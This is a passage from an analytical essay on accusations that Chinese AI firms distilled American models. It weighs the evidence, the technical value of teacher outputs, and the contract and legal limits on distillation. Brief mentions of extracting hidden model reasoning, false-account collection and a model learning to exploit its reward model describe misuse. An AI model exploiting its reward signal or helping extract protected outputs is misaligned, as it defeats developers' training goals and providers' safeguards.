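Later versions explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for a year, with updates in March, August and September 2025 and the final V3.2 in December. If "V3" covers all of these, every model on the list could have been a teacher. But the agencies' period ends in mid-2025, before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, so in that case the period is wrong. Later versions don't explain the claim about R1, because its last update came out before Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

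The most charitable reading is that the agencies merged the teachers of several DeepSeek models into one list and were careless about the end date. But the list still does little to support their claim that DeepSeek used distilled data for R1, released in early 2025. It also omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model whose performance R1 matched. The skills on DeepSeek's list are surprising too, because they include legal work, coaching and creative writing but not the mathematics that made R1 famous.

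MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies say the company used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model in late 2025. MiniMax released M2 in October and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim fits only a later version, such as M2.1, which came out in December.

The list for Moonshot has 18 entries, including gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an OpenAI account, a proxy service or a false name. Training on its outputs would still be distillation, but it would not be evidence of the unauthorised access that the agencies describe. The list also names both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are the same Google model. It includes GPT-3 too, but OpenAI withdrew the original versions from its API in January 2024, well before mid-2025, when the agencies' account of Moonshot's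 campaign begins. The agencies may have meant GPT-3.5.

A more important claim about Moonshot is that it took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. The timing is possible, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for all customers around 10 June, after the Commerce Department placed export controls on it. Unless access resumed in time, Moonshot must have collected the data before the shutdown. Moonshot might also have used Fable 5 partly for testing, since the company said on its website that K3 still trailed Fable 5 overall.

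The agencies also call DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

The main accusation could be true despite these errors. Agencies that intercept communications may know things they cannot publish, and odd labels such as "API rule-driven tasks" could have come from a company's internal files. But the advisory is a poor source for claims that a particular teacher trained a particular student. Anyone who repeats its lists should first check that the teacher existed when the student was being trained.

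### China's reply

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

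The Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer, saying that the accusations are groundless and have no legal basis, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique developers around the world use to learn from one another's models, and that calling it an attack shows American anxiety and a double standard. It promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* quotes the ministry accusing Washington of "using the crackdown on distillation as a pretext to achieve industrial monopoly". In May, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) had similarly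 described distillation as a widely accepted industry technique.

China's Ministry of Commerce had already defended Moonshot against American officials' accusation that it distilled American models to build Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry's statement on that dispute, flatly rejects the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models but also argues that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a translator's introduction. These positions are consistent only if the ministry was denying theft rather than distillation itself.

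The charge of a double standard has some substance. Chen and Li cite a July statement by the ministry that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and Nvidia did train on answers from Kimi K3 and other Chinese models. If the agencies are right about K3, Nvidia may even have indirectly trained on some of Claude's abilities. But Moonshot offers K3 as an open model, while Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts on a service closed to Chinese companies. The ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address those accounts. Chen and Li's stronger objection is that the agencies published no evidence for their accusations.

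Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting in cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

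### OpenAI's second case

In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, OpenAI said that a group of users had extracted normally hidden reasoning from its models without breaking its encryption or getting into its databases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first saw a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully stopped the campaign.

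OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity on the 15,000 accounts to people working on Moonshot's behalf, and said it didn't know whether all the activity was related. It described the activity as "consistent with adversarial distillation", which is a weaker claim than saying that anyone had trained a model on the results.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the 16,000 prompts, so most of the reasoning OpenAI saw leaving its service came too late to be used in training Kimi K3. It could have been used to train a later model.

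Johnson reports that OpenAI's post cites no technical evidence for the attribution, and that OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". Outside researchers had told OpenAI about a similar weakness in August. Their report makes it more credible that someone could have extracted the hidden reasoning, but it isn't evidence of who did. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and had not received a reply by publication.

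This is OpenAI's most detailed account of a campaign, but its attribution is harder to assess than Anthropic's, because Anthropic explained what kinds of records had led it to each company. OpenAI may have equally good records. Describing how it recognised the operators would help them avoid detection next time, so it has a reasonable motive for secrecy, but secrecy would also make a mistaken attribution harder to discover.

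### What Chinese researchers have published

Many Chinese researchers have named American models as their teacher models in published papers, which anyone can check. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for an investigation published in November 2026. Three of the papers show how much the practice varies.

In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the answers before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao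 Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of programming agents to help train a smaller model to organise such work. The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents from military and security research found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* also says that Chinese researchers explicitly describe distilling the reasoning of Western models.

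In these papers, the researchers themselves say that the outputs went into training, which traffic records don't show. But a paper that names GPT-4o as the teacher doesn't establish that its authors used false accounts, and a research project on small Qwen models doesn't show how Alibaba trained its flagship models. The April 2025 paper also doesn't confirm the US agencies' allegation that Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025.

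Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. This is consistent with the agencies' phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness", but does not support the stronger claim that Beijing directs the practice.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. None of the published papers can show which view is right, because each describes one project.

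### Musk's testimony about xAI

The most direct admission about a leading developer came from Elon Musk, who testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his American company xAI, which makes the Grok models, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

Testimony from the head of a company about its own conduct is strong evidence, particularly when the admission could embarrass him. It establishes more about xAI than any published traffic record does about Moonshot. But "partly" does not specify which GPT models xAI used, which Grok models learned from them, how much data was involved or how xAI obtained it.

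American officials have presented xAI as a victim of distillation, but Musk has said that xAI has also practised it. His admission also complicates the joint advisory, in which the agencies list Grok 4 as one of DeepSeek's teachers and Grok Code Fast-1 as one of Moonshot's. If those Grok models learned from GPT, a Chinese model distilled from them could show traces of GPT that it acquired through Grok.

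### How strong each case is

The grades in the table rate the public evidence that each company trained a model on another company's outputs. They do not cover whether the company broke a contract or a law, or how much the training helped.

| Company | Best public evidence | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Its researchers' paper naming GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Covers only smaller Qwen models | Strong |
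| xAI | Musk's testimony | No models, dates or amounts | Strong |
| DeepSeek | Separate traffic reports from OpenAI and Anthropic | No published logs, and a partial denial | Moderate |
| Moonshot | Separate traffic reports from Anthropic and OpenAI | No published logs | Moderate |
| MiniMax | Anthropic's traffic report, matched to product plans | One company's account, possibly mixed with ordinary coding | Moderate |
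| StepFun and Z.AI | The US agencies' statement | No public way to check it | Weak |

A weak grade means that outsiders have little evidence to examine, not that the company is probably innocent. Z.AI, for example, is accused of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. If it did, OpenAI should have extensive records of it. The grading is also biased towards companies that hide their methods. It is easy to establish what Alibaba's researchers did because they published a paper, while a company that collected ten times as much data and published nothing would get a lower grade.

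The accusers could strengthen the moderate cases without revealing their detection methods by letting an independent auditor examine dated logs and the basis for each attribution, then publish a conclusion. The accused companies could let an auditor search their training data for a set of logged Claude answers. A court could order both sides to produce such records, but when Anthropic made its accusations in February, Lichtenberg reported that it had not announced any lawsuits against the three companies.

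## How much of a student's ability comes from its teacher

Even if the logs confirmed every accusation, a court could use them to determine only what a company collected, not how much the data improved its model. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns and report no measurement of the effect on any model.

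People who train models tend to think the teacher contributes less. Lambert wrote on Interconnects in February 2026 that he would not call distillation "a crucial factor" in the accused companies' post-training. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, wrote in June that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese developers "massively". The two people familiar with Chinese developers who spoke to Reuters listed distillation alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne. Lambert and Millidge both have an interest in the answer because their own organisations train on other models' outputs, but they also know the work first-hand.

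*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sides with the agencies and argues that running these campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't worthwhile. That is a good reason to think the data is worth more than it costs, but a company would also pay for cheap data that made its model only slightly better.

### Counting the tokens

Lambert assumed that each exchange with Claude was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long. The table applies this range to Anthropic's exchange counts and adds a much lower figure for comparison.

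| Company | Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax | 16.4 million | 16.4 billion | 164 billion | 410 billion |

Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion, so he thinks this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, though, the two companies' combined total would be smaller than Olmo 3's set.

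Anthropic hasn't published the average number of tokens per exchange. A chat reply may be a few hundred tokens long. A coding agent often resends its whole history with every request, so a count that includes prompts can reach tens of thousands, most of them repeated text that Claude didn't write. The agencies describe the six companies' combined total as "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests", which suggests thousands of tokens per exchange or fewer, but the phrase is too loose to establish the average.

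A student would also never train on much of this text. Lambert says developers mostly use a strong model to process and refine existing data, which takes many tokens to produce a few good ones.

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on an estimated 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says that even if the traffic were divided among the three companies, it would be larger than that "by orders of magnitude". An equal split of Lambert's total would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the R1 data. But the real split was so uneven that DeepSeek's share comes out smaller than the R1 data.

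Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a "negligible" effect on its next model. He may be right, but we can't tell from the number alone, because the best student in *OpenThoughts-Agent* learned from only 100,000 examples. A set of that size can teach a small model a new skill, but would probably add much less to a large model whose developer already has good data for that skill.

### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

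Lambert and Millidge's main argument is that much of a current model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, where a teacher's answers can't replace the student's. Let $A(y)$ be an answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Training moves the student's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim q}\big[A(\hat y)\,\nabla\log q(\hat y\mid x)\big]$$

where the average runs over answers sampled from the student, $q$. To use answers from a teacher, $p$, a developer would have to multiply each one's contribution by $q(y\mid x)/p(y\mid x)$, to correct for how much more often the teacher writes it. Suppose the student gives each token of a 1,000-token answer 90% of the probability the teacher does. The weight is then $0.9^{1000}$, or about $10^{-46}$, so the answer counts for practically nothing. Commercial APIs don't reveal $p$ anyway. If the developer drops the weights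 and keeps only the correct answers, the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning on filtered data.

A teacher's answers can still help a student start learning from its own attempts. Suppose a student makes 16 attempts at each problem and solves a hard one once in 1,000 tries. Only 1.6% of its groups of 16 attempts at that problem will contain a success, and the rest will give it nothing to learn from. If fine-tuning on a teacher's answers raises the success rate to 5%, 56% of the groups will contain one.

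Millidge calls such answers "cold-start data". A developer without a teacher can sample many attempts from its own model, fine-tune on the correct ones and repeat. This works but uses more compute. He says it is harder to build varied tasks that the model can't cheat on and to cope with errors in the checker than to get the first successes, which is rarely the bottleneck.

Lambert argues in a later essay, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that distillation is "becoming less impactful" as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. He expects it to help most when a developer enters a new field, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3, which contradicts the agencies' claim about that model.

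### Reasoning without a teacher's answers

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best evidence that a model can learn to reason without this kind of start. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training it from the V3 base model with no fine-tuning first, using a program that rewarded correct final answers and the required format. Over 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. R1-Zero was much worse than R1 at following instructions (46.6 against 83.3 on one test), and it sometimes mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning.

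*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports large gains from DeepSeek's approach on a range of open base models, and finds that ordinary fine-tuning beforehand may hold back advanced reasoning. Microsoft AI (2026) says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from other companies' models, and reports a score of 97.0% on AIME 2025.

R1-Zero shows that a developer needn't deliberately collect a teacher's reasoning, but none of this evidence proves that a model can do without other models' text altogether. Besides the answers from OpenAI's models, V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematical and programming text, which DeepSeek says let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Millidge doubts that Microsoft removed every reasoning trace from its data, because the web is now full of them.

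The method also depends on a reliable checker. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek had people create training examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps, because longer training taught the model to exploit its reward model. An outside teacher or judge is likely more useful on such tasks than on contest mathematics.

### What a good start saves

Even in mathematics, fine-tuning on good examples can replace a lot of reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek fine-tuned the V3 base model on a few thousand reasoning examples, its AIME score rose to 59.0%. That increase was about 70% of the gain R1-Zero made in 10,400 training steps. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, some of the examples were cleaned-up outputs from R1-Zero, so DeepSeek had to pay for reinforcement learning to produce those. A company that could collect equally good examples from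 someone else's model would avoid much of that cost.

Reinforcement learning was a modest expense in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took about $1 million of GPU time, compared with about $5 million for pretraining. Epoch assumed many more attempts per step than DeepSeek later reported, so the training runs probably cost less, though this excludes failed experiments and salaries. Reinforcement learning runs have since grown, so training on a stronger model's answers instead may now save more.

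CNAS argues that the savings also compound, because a student that starts out stronger solves harder problems during reinforcement learning. Its solutions can then go into the training data for the next model, which starts at a higher level.

A teacher can also help during reinforcement learning without supplying any of the attempts. Lambert says prompts are now often the hardest thing to obtain, especially ones that come with a working environment for a model to practise in. A strong model can write these, and it can grade the student on things no simple program can check, such as whether a large codebase still works properly after translation into another programming language.

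Lambert doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models to grade attempts during training, because the models cost too much and their grades are messy. DeepSeek's case supports him. If DeepSeek had used each of its 150,000 exchanges to grade one attempt, they would have covered 293 steps of a run like R1-Zero's. But they could have been enough to train a reward model, since DeepSeek trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on only 66,000 pairs.

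Some of the largest reported savings aren't possible with a closed teacher. Qwen's tenfold saving from on-policy distillation, for example, depended on token probabilities that Claude's API doesn't provide. Developers can still use the method with their own models as teachers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4's developers used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each subject, then distilled the specialists into one model.

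Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation might let a company get close to the leading models' broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, so on this estimate distillation would narrow the gap but not close it. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is thin. For example, Olmo 3 matched or beat similar open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe. The savings can be far larger for a narrow skill. Qwen models distilled from R1 apparently needed less than a hundredth of the pretraining compute that their scores on one mathematics benchmark would otherwise have required.

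A teacher can save a company a lot of money in the short term and still be replaceable. China has few firms that sell expert-written training data, and CNAS takes this as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, also describes a shortage, but expects losing access to the teacher to be only a temporary setback because a data industry is fairly easy to build. The loss would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot most, since Alibaba and ByteDance can use data from their other businesses.

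### Why the gap between models cannot settle it

Chinese models usually trail American ones by some months. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's estimate that V4 is about three to six months behind, and cites other estimates that put the U.S. lead at roughly seven months. A student trained on a rival's newest model would trail it by about that much, but so would a company that had less compute, or one that copied published ideas and trained entirely on its own data.

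The size of the gap also depends on release dates. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the gap is usually measured by how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level. Suppose a follower releases a model every six months, and each one matches the best model of six months earlier. The gap is six months on release day and almost twelve on the day before the next release, even though the follower's methods haven't changed.

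Looking at which skills lag doesn't help much either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on software repairs than on abstract puzzles. Programming skill may be easier to distil, but Chinese companies may also have used more of their limited compute on it because customers pay for it. Epoch AI reasoned that companies that learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and could devote a larger share of their research compute to final training runs. MiniMax fitted this pattern, but Z.AI didn't.

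A model that outperforms another may still have been distilled from it. In April 2026 the White House said that models distilled without permission do not match the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM 5.1's cybersecurity skills. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of Sonnet's strength to distillation from versions of Opus.

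### The experiment that could answer the question

A developer could measure an outside teacher's contribution by training the same base model twice on the same total budget, once with the teacher's data and once without. In the run without the teacher, the developer should be able to spend the money saved on more reinforcement learning or human-written examples. Otherwise the experiment would show only that extra data helps. The developer should compare the two models after reinforcement learning, since it can increase or reduce the effect of the teacher's data.

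CNAS describes a similar experiment and explains why outsiders can't run it on the accused companies' models. Outsiders don't have the base models, the companies' own training data or the distilled answers, and a full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An accused company could run the experiment, but would have little reason to publish a result that made its teacher look important.

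Results from small experiments are mixed. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3% on school mathematics after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on commercial models' reasoning. On harder problems, its score rose only from 11% to 12%–16%. The comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning.

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the experiment needed in *RL Starts before RL*. Their teacher was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They prepared the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen student in three ways, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The table gives averages on eight text benchmarks.

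| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 |

The three versions scored almost the same before reinforcement learning but were nearly 12 points apart afterwards. On-policy distillation helped a great deal, while fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, which is all an ordinary API allows, made the student score lower than it did with no teacher. Dong and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the student's predictions of its next step too certain, leaving fewer alternatives to explore during reinforcement learning.

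In a second set of tests, on questions with images, students learned from the teacher's full probabilities on either their own text or the teacher's. With the better of two training objectives, the student trained on its own text scored 64.9, and the one trained on the teacher's text scored 59.2. A student with no teacher scored 61.7. This supports Lambert and Millidge's view that a student's own attempts matter, but also shows that a teacher can add a lot by scoring them.

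The study doesn't settle the dispute about Chinese companies. The student was small, its teacher came from the same family, and the distilled versions used extra compute before reinforcement learning began. Alibaba also distilled its small Qwen3 models from larger ones, so even the version that went straight to reinforcement learning may already have learned from a teacher. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that on small models, reinforcement learning alone mostly beat distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. The students in that paper were weaker to begin with, which may be why a teacher's answers helped them.

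Researchers could run a more informative test at moderate cost with Olmo 3's base model, because its pretraining data is public and they could check it for other models' text. They would fine-tune one of two copies on a commercial teacher's answers, with the seller's permission, and then give both copies the same reinforcement learning. They would keep training the untaught copy without a teacher until it performed as well as the taught one. If the untaught copy needed three times as much compute in total, with the cost of the answers counted in the taught copy's total, the teacher would have reduced the compute needed for the tested tasks by a factor of three.

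## What contracts, licences and the law allow

Anyone who ran that comparison with a commercial teacher would need the seller's permission, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict using their models to build competing ones. The small laboratory accepted two such contracts, one for the teacher and one for the judge, and its base model came with a licence. Breaking one of these agreements is not necessarily illegal, and most claims a seller might bring over distillation look weak under US law.

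### What the three sellers forbid

Businesses and developers who accepted OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement promised not to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products and services. The agreement has two exceptions. Customers may fine-tune models that OpenAI offers for that purpose. They may also train models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they don't distribute or sell them. Both exceptions date back at least to OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023). ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' contracts, dates the current agreement 1 January 2026 in *OpenAI Business Terms*. OpenAI still restricted competing models, with exceptions, in November 2026, according to the Reuters investigation on AsiaOne.

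Individual ChatGPT users instead accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which contain the same ban with no exception for classifiers and also prohibit extracting outputs automatically. A laboratory that collected fifty thousand answers by running a script on the ChatGPT website would break the rule against automatic extraction however it used the answers.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, a customer must not "access the Services to build a competing product or service". This includes training competing models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. The customer also must not support anyone else's attempt to do so.

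Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train specialised tools that don't compete with Claude, such as sentiment classifiers, summarisers and search tools, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The page is hard to apply because it also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets", and the obvious way to train a summariser with Claude is to use Claude's summaries as the targets. Elsewhere, it requires Anthropic's written permission for training any AI model at all, so a cautious customer would ask first.

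Google's restriction has become narrower. Its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using the services to develop any machine-learning models. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, bar developers from using "the Services to develop models that compete with the Services". Developers still may not train any model on answers that draw on Google Search. If the small laboratory turned on search to get more up-to-date answers, it could not use them to train even a private spam filter.

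### Whether a ranking or a reward model counts

These restrictions almost certainly cover a judge's rankings, even when its whole reply is the digit "1". OpenAI defines output as whatever its services return in response to the customer's input, and a single digit fits that definition. Anthropic and Google forbid using their services to build competitors, so under their terms it hardly matters whether a ranking is an output.

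The providers' terms may also cover testing. A developer who has Gemini grade a rival assistant on a benchmark isn't training on the grades, but is arguably still using Gemini to develop that assistant. On this reading, Anthropic could show a breach without proving that DeepSeek used Claude's grades for training rather than only for evaluation.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's terms allow a laboratory to train a reward model on OpenAI's output. A reward model sorts answers from better to worse, so the exception for models that "categorize, classify, or organize data" plausibly covers one that the laboratory keeps to itself. But the laboratory wants the reward model in order to train an assistant, and OpenAI could reply that the exception permits only the reward model, because the assistant would still be developed indirectly with OpenAI's output. That seems the better reading, since otherwise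 anyone could get around the ban by adding a reward model. A laboratory that used DPO could not make this argument, because DPO trains the assistant directly on the verdicts.

Neither Anthropic nor Google mentions reward models in these terms. The table gives the most natural reading of each company's wording.

| Use | OpenAI, business customers | Anthropic | Google, Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
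| Answers used to train a rival assistant | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Rankings used to train a rival assistant | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Reward model used to train a rival assistant | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Private classifier for sorting email | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless trained on search-based answers |
| The same classifier, published | Allowed only if it does not compete | Allowed only if it does not compete | Allowed only if it does not compete |

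Much depends on what "compete" means. OpenAI doesn't define it in the agreement, and Google gives only the Gemini API and Google AI Studio as examples of what a model must not compete with. The small laboratory could argue that an assistant for its own staff competes with nobody. OpenAI could answer that the staff would otherwise have paid for ChatGPT. If the laboratory offers the assistant to the public, it has no good argument left and breaks its agreements with the sellers of both the teacher and the judge. If it wants only an email classifier, it can probably use all three companies' models.

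A customer might also try closing its account before training begins. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI lists the clauses that continue after the contract ends, and the ban on competing models is not among them. The customer could argue that the ban ended with the contract, at least for training that had not started. This argument would be harder to make against Anthropic, because its list includes any provision that must continue in order to fulfil its purpose.

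### Data that someone else generated

The laboratory might instead download a public data set of GPT answers. A contract generally binds only those who agree to it, so someone who has never accepted OpenAI's terms has made OpenAI no promise about the data. Hartford's *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* argues on this basis that the customer who generated the answers owns them, can publish them under a permissive licence, and does not pass OpenAI's restrictions on to later users. Hartford is a developer, not a legal authority, but the argument is sound, though limited.

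Most laboratories that download such data probably have their own OpenAI accounts, which weakens their position because account holders promise not to use "Output" to build competitors. But OpenAI defines "Output" as what a customer receives in response to their own input, and adds that responses generated for other users are not the customer's output. A laboratory could therefore argue that its promise covers only the answers it requested itself. Google and Anthropic forbid using their services to build a competitor, but a laboratory that only downloads a file has not used the services for that.

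The publisher of the data set takes more of the risk, particularly with Claude's answers. Anthropic forbids supporting a third party's attempt to build a competitor, and publishing Claude's answers with instructions for training a chatbot may count as such support. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no equally broad clause. A laboratory that paid someone to generate the data would be in a worse position than one that found it online, because American courts generally allow claims against a company that knowingly induces another to break a contract.

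An Apache or MIT licence on a data set shows that the publisher permits reuse. It doesn't show that the publisher complied with its agreement with the company that sold the answers, or had the right to include the prompts, which people may have written.

### Open-weight licences

The laboratory could avoid most of these problems by choosing an open-weight teacher with a suitable licence. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allows people to distil it into other models. Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for many Qwen models, as does OpenAI for gpt-oss. That licence sets conditions on redistributing the model, such as keeping copyright notices, but none on using its output. A developer can therefore train a competitor to ChatGPT on answers from gpt-oss, but not on answers from OpenAI's API.

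Meta released the first LLaMA for non-commercial research only. With Llama 2, in July 2023, it allowed commercial use but barred people from using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. It dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 a year later. Anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama 3.1's outputs must instead put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. If the small laboratory had Llama 3.1 write its fifty thousand answers and trained a Qwen base model on them, it would have to follow this naming rule when distributing the trained model. The rule covers Llama's "results" as well as its outputs, so it probably also applies if the laboratory uses Llama only as the judge.

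OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through a single API. Its *Distillation* describes an option that lets customers limit their requests to models whose developers allow distillation. OpenRouter labels the models on a best-effort basis and tells customers to check the licence themselves. This advice is sensible because a yes-or-no label can't show a condition like Meta's naming rule.

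An open licence covers only the rights of the company that grants it. If DeepSeek did train R1 on answers it obtained from OpenAI in breach of contract, OpenAI would have a complaint against DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's licence could not cancel that complaint. But the small laboratory would not have broken any promise by training on R1's answers.

### Copyright and trade secrets

A seller that could rely on copyright or trade-secret law would not need a contract with the distiller. In an essay first published by Lawfare in July 2026, Sokhansanj reviews the possible claims under US law and finds that most apply poorly to distillation.

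Copyright can protect a model's software, but a distiller copies only the text the model generated. An AI system cannot be an author under US law, so that text has copyright protection only if a person contributed enough of the creative work. Even where a copyright exists, the seller usually no longer holds it, since OpenAI and Anthropic both assign the customer whatever rights they have in the outputs. Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms, so a customer who breaks them might not receive the rights, if there were any to assign.

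Patents don't help the seller much either. Training on a model's answers does not in itself use a patented method, and Sokhansanj notes that the leading AI companies haven't claimed that it does.

Information can be a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A model's parameters can meet that test, but a distiller never obtains them. Ordinary answers don't meet it, because the company provides them to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj concludes that a trade secret claim over the distillation campaigns the AI companies have described is very unlikely to succeed.

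The best precedent for AI companies is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a dispute over life-insurance quotes. The defendants had allegedly scraped so many quotes from a public website that they acquired a valuable part of the database behind it, and a federal appeals court allowed the trade-secret claim to proceed. An AI company could similarly argue that, although any customer can get any one of its answers, millions of them together reveal something no ordinary customer could learn. It could add that distillers needed networks of false accounts to collect so many.

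Sokhansanj thinks this stretches the case too far, because *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. Also, someone who scrapes enough quotes has the database's actual records, whereas a student trained on millions of Claude's answers has its own parameters, which make it behave more like Claude in some respects. The argument from *Compulife* would be more persuasive if a company could show that a student had reproduced a specific secret.

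Sokhansanj acknowledged that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning or token probabilities, but wrote that there was no evidence they could. Two months later, OpenAI said that users had extracted hidden reasoning from its models in July. OpenAI withholds that reasoning from all its customers, so it has a much better claim that the material is secret. This is now the most promising kind of trade-secret case, though OpenAI would still have to prove who took the reasoning and that they used improper means. An earlier lawsuit claimed that jailbreaking a model was misappropriation, but observers thought the claim doubtful, and the parties settled before the court ruled on it.

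### Breach of contract

The seller can bring a contract claim without showing that anyone owns the answers. If the laboratory opened the account in its own name and used the answers to build a competing assistant, it broke the contract. It is harder to say what the seller could win.

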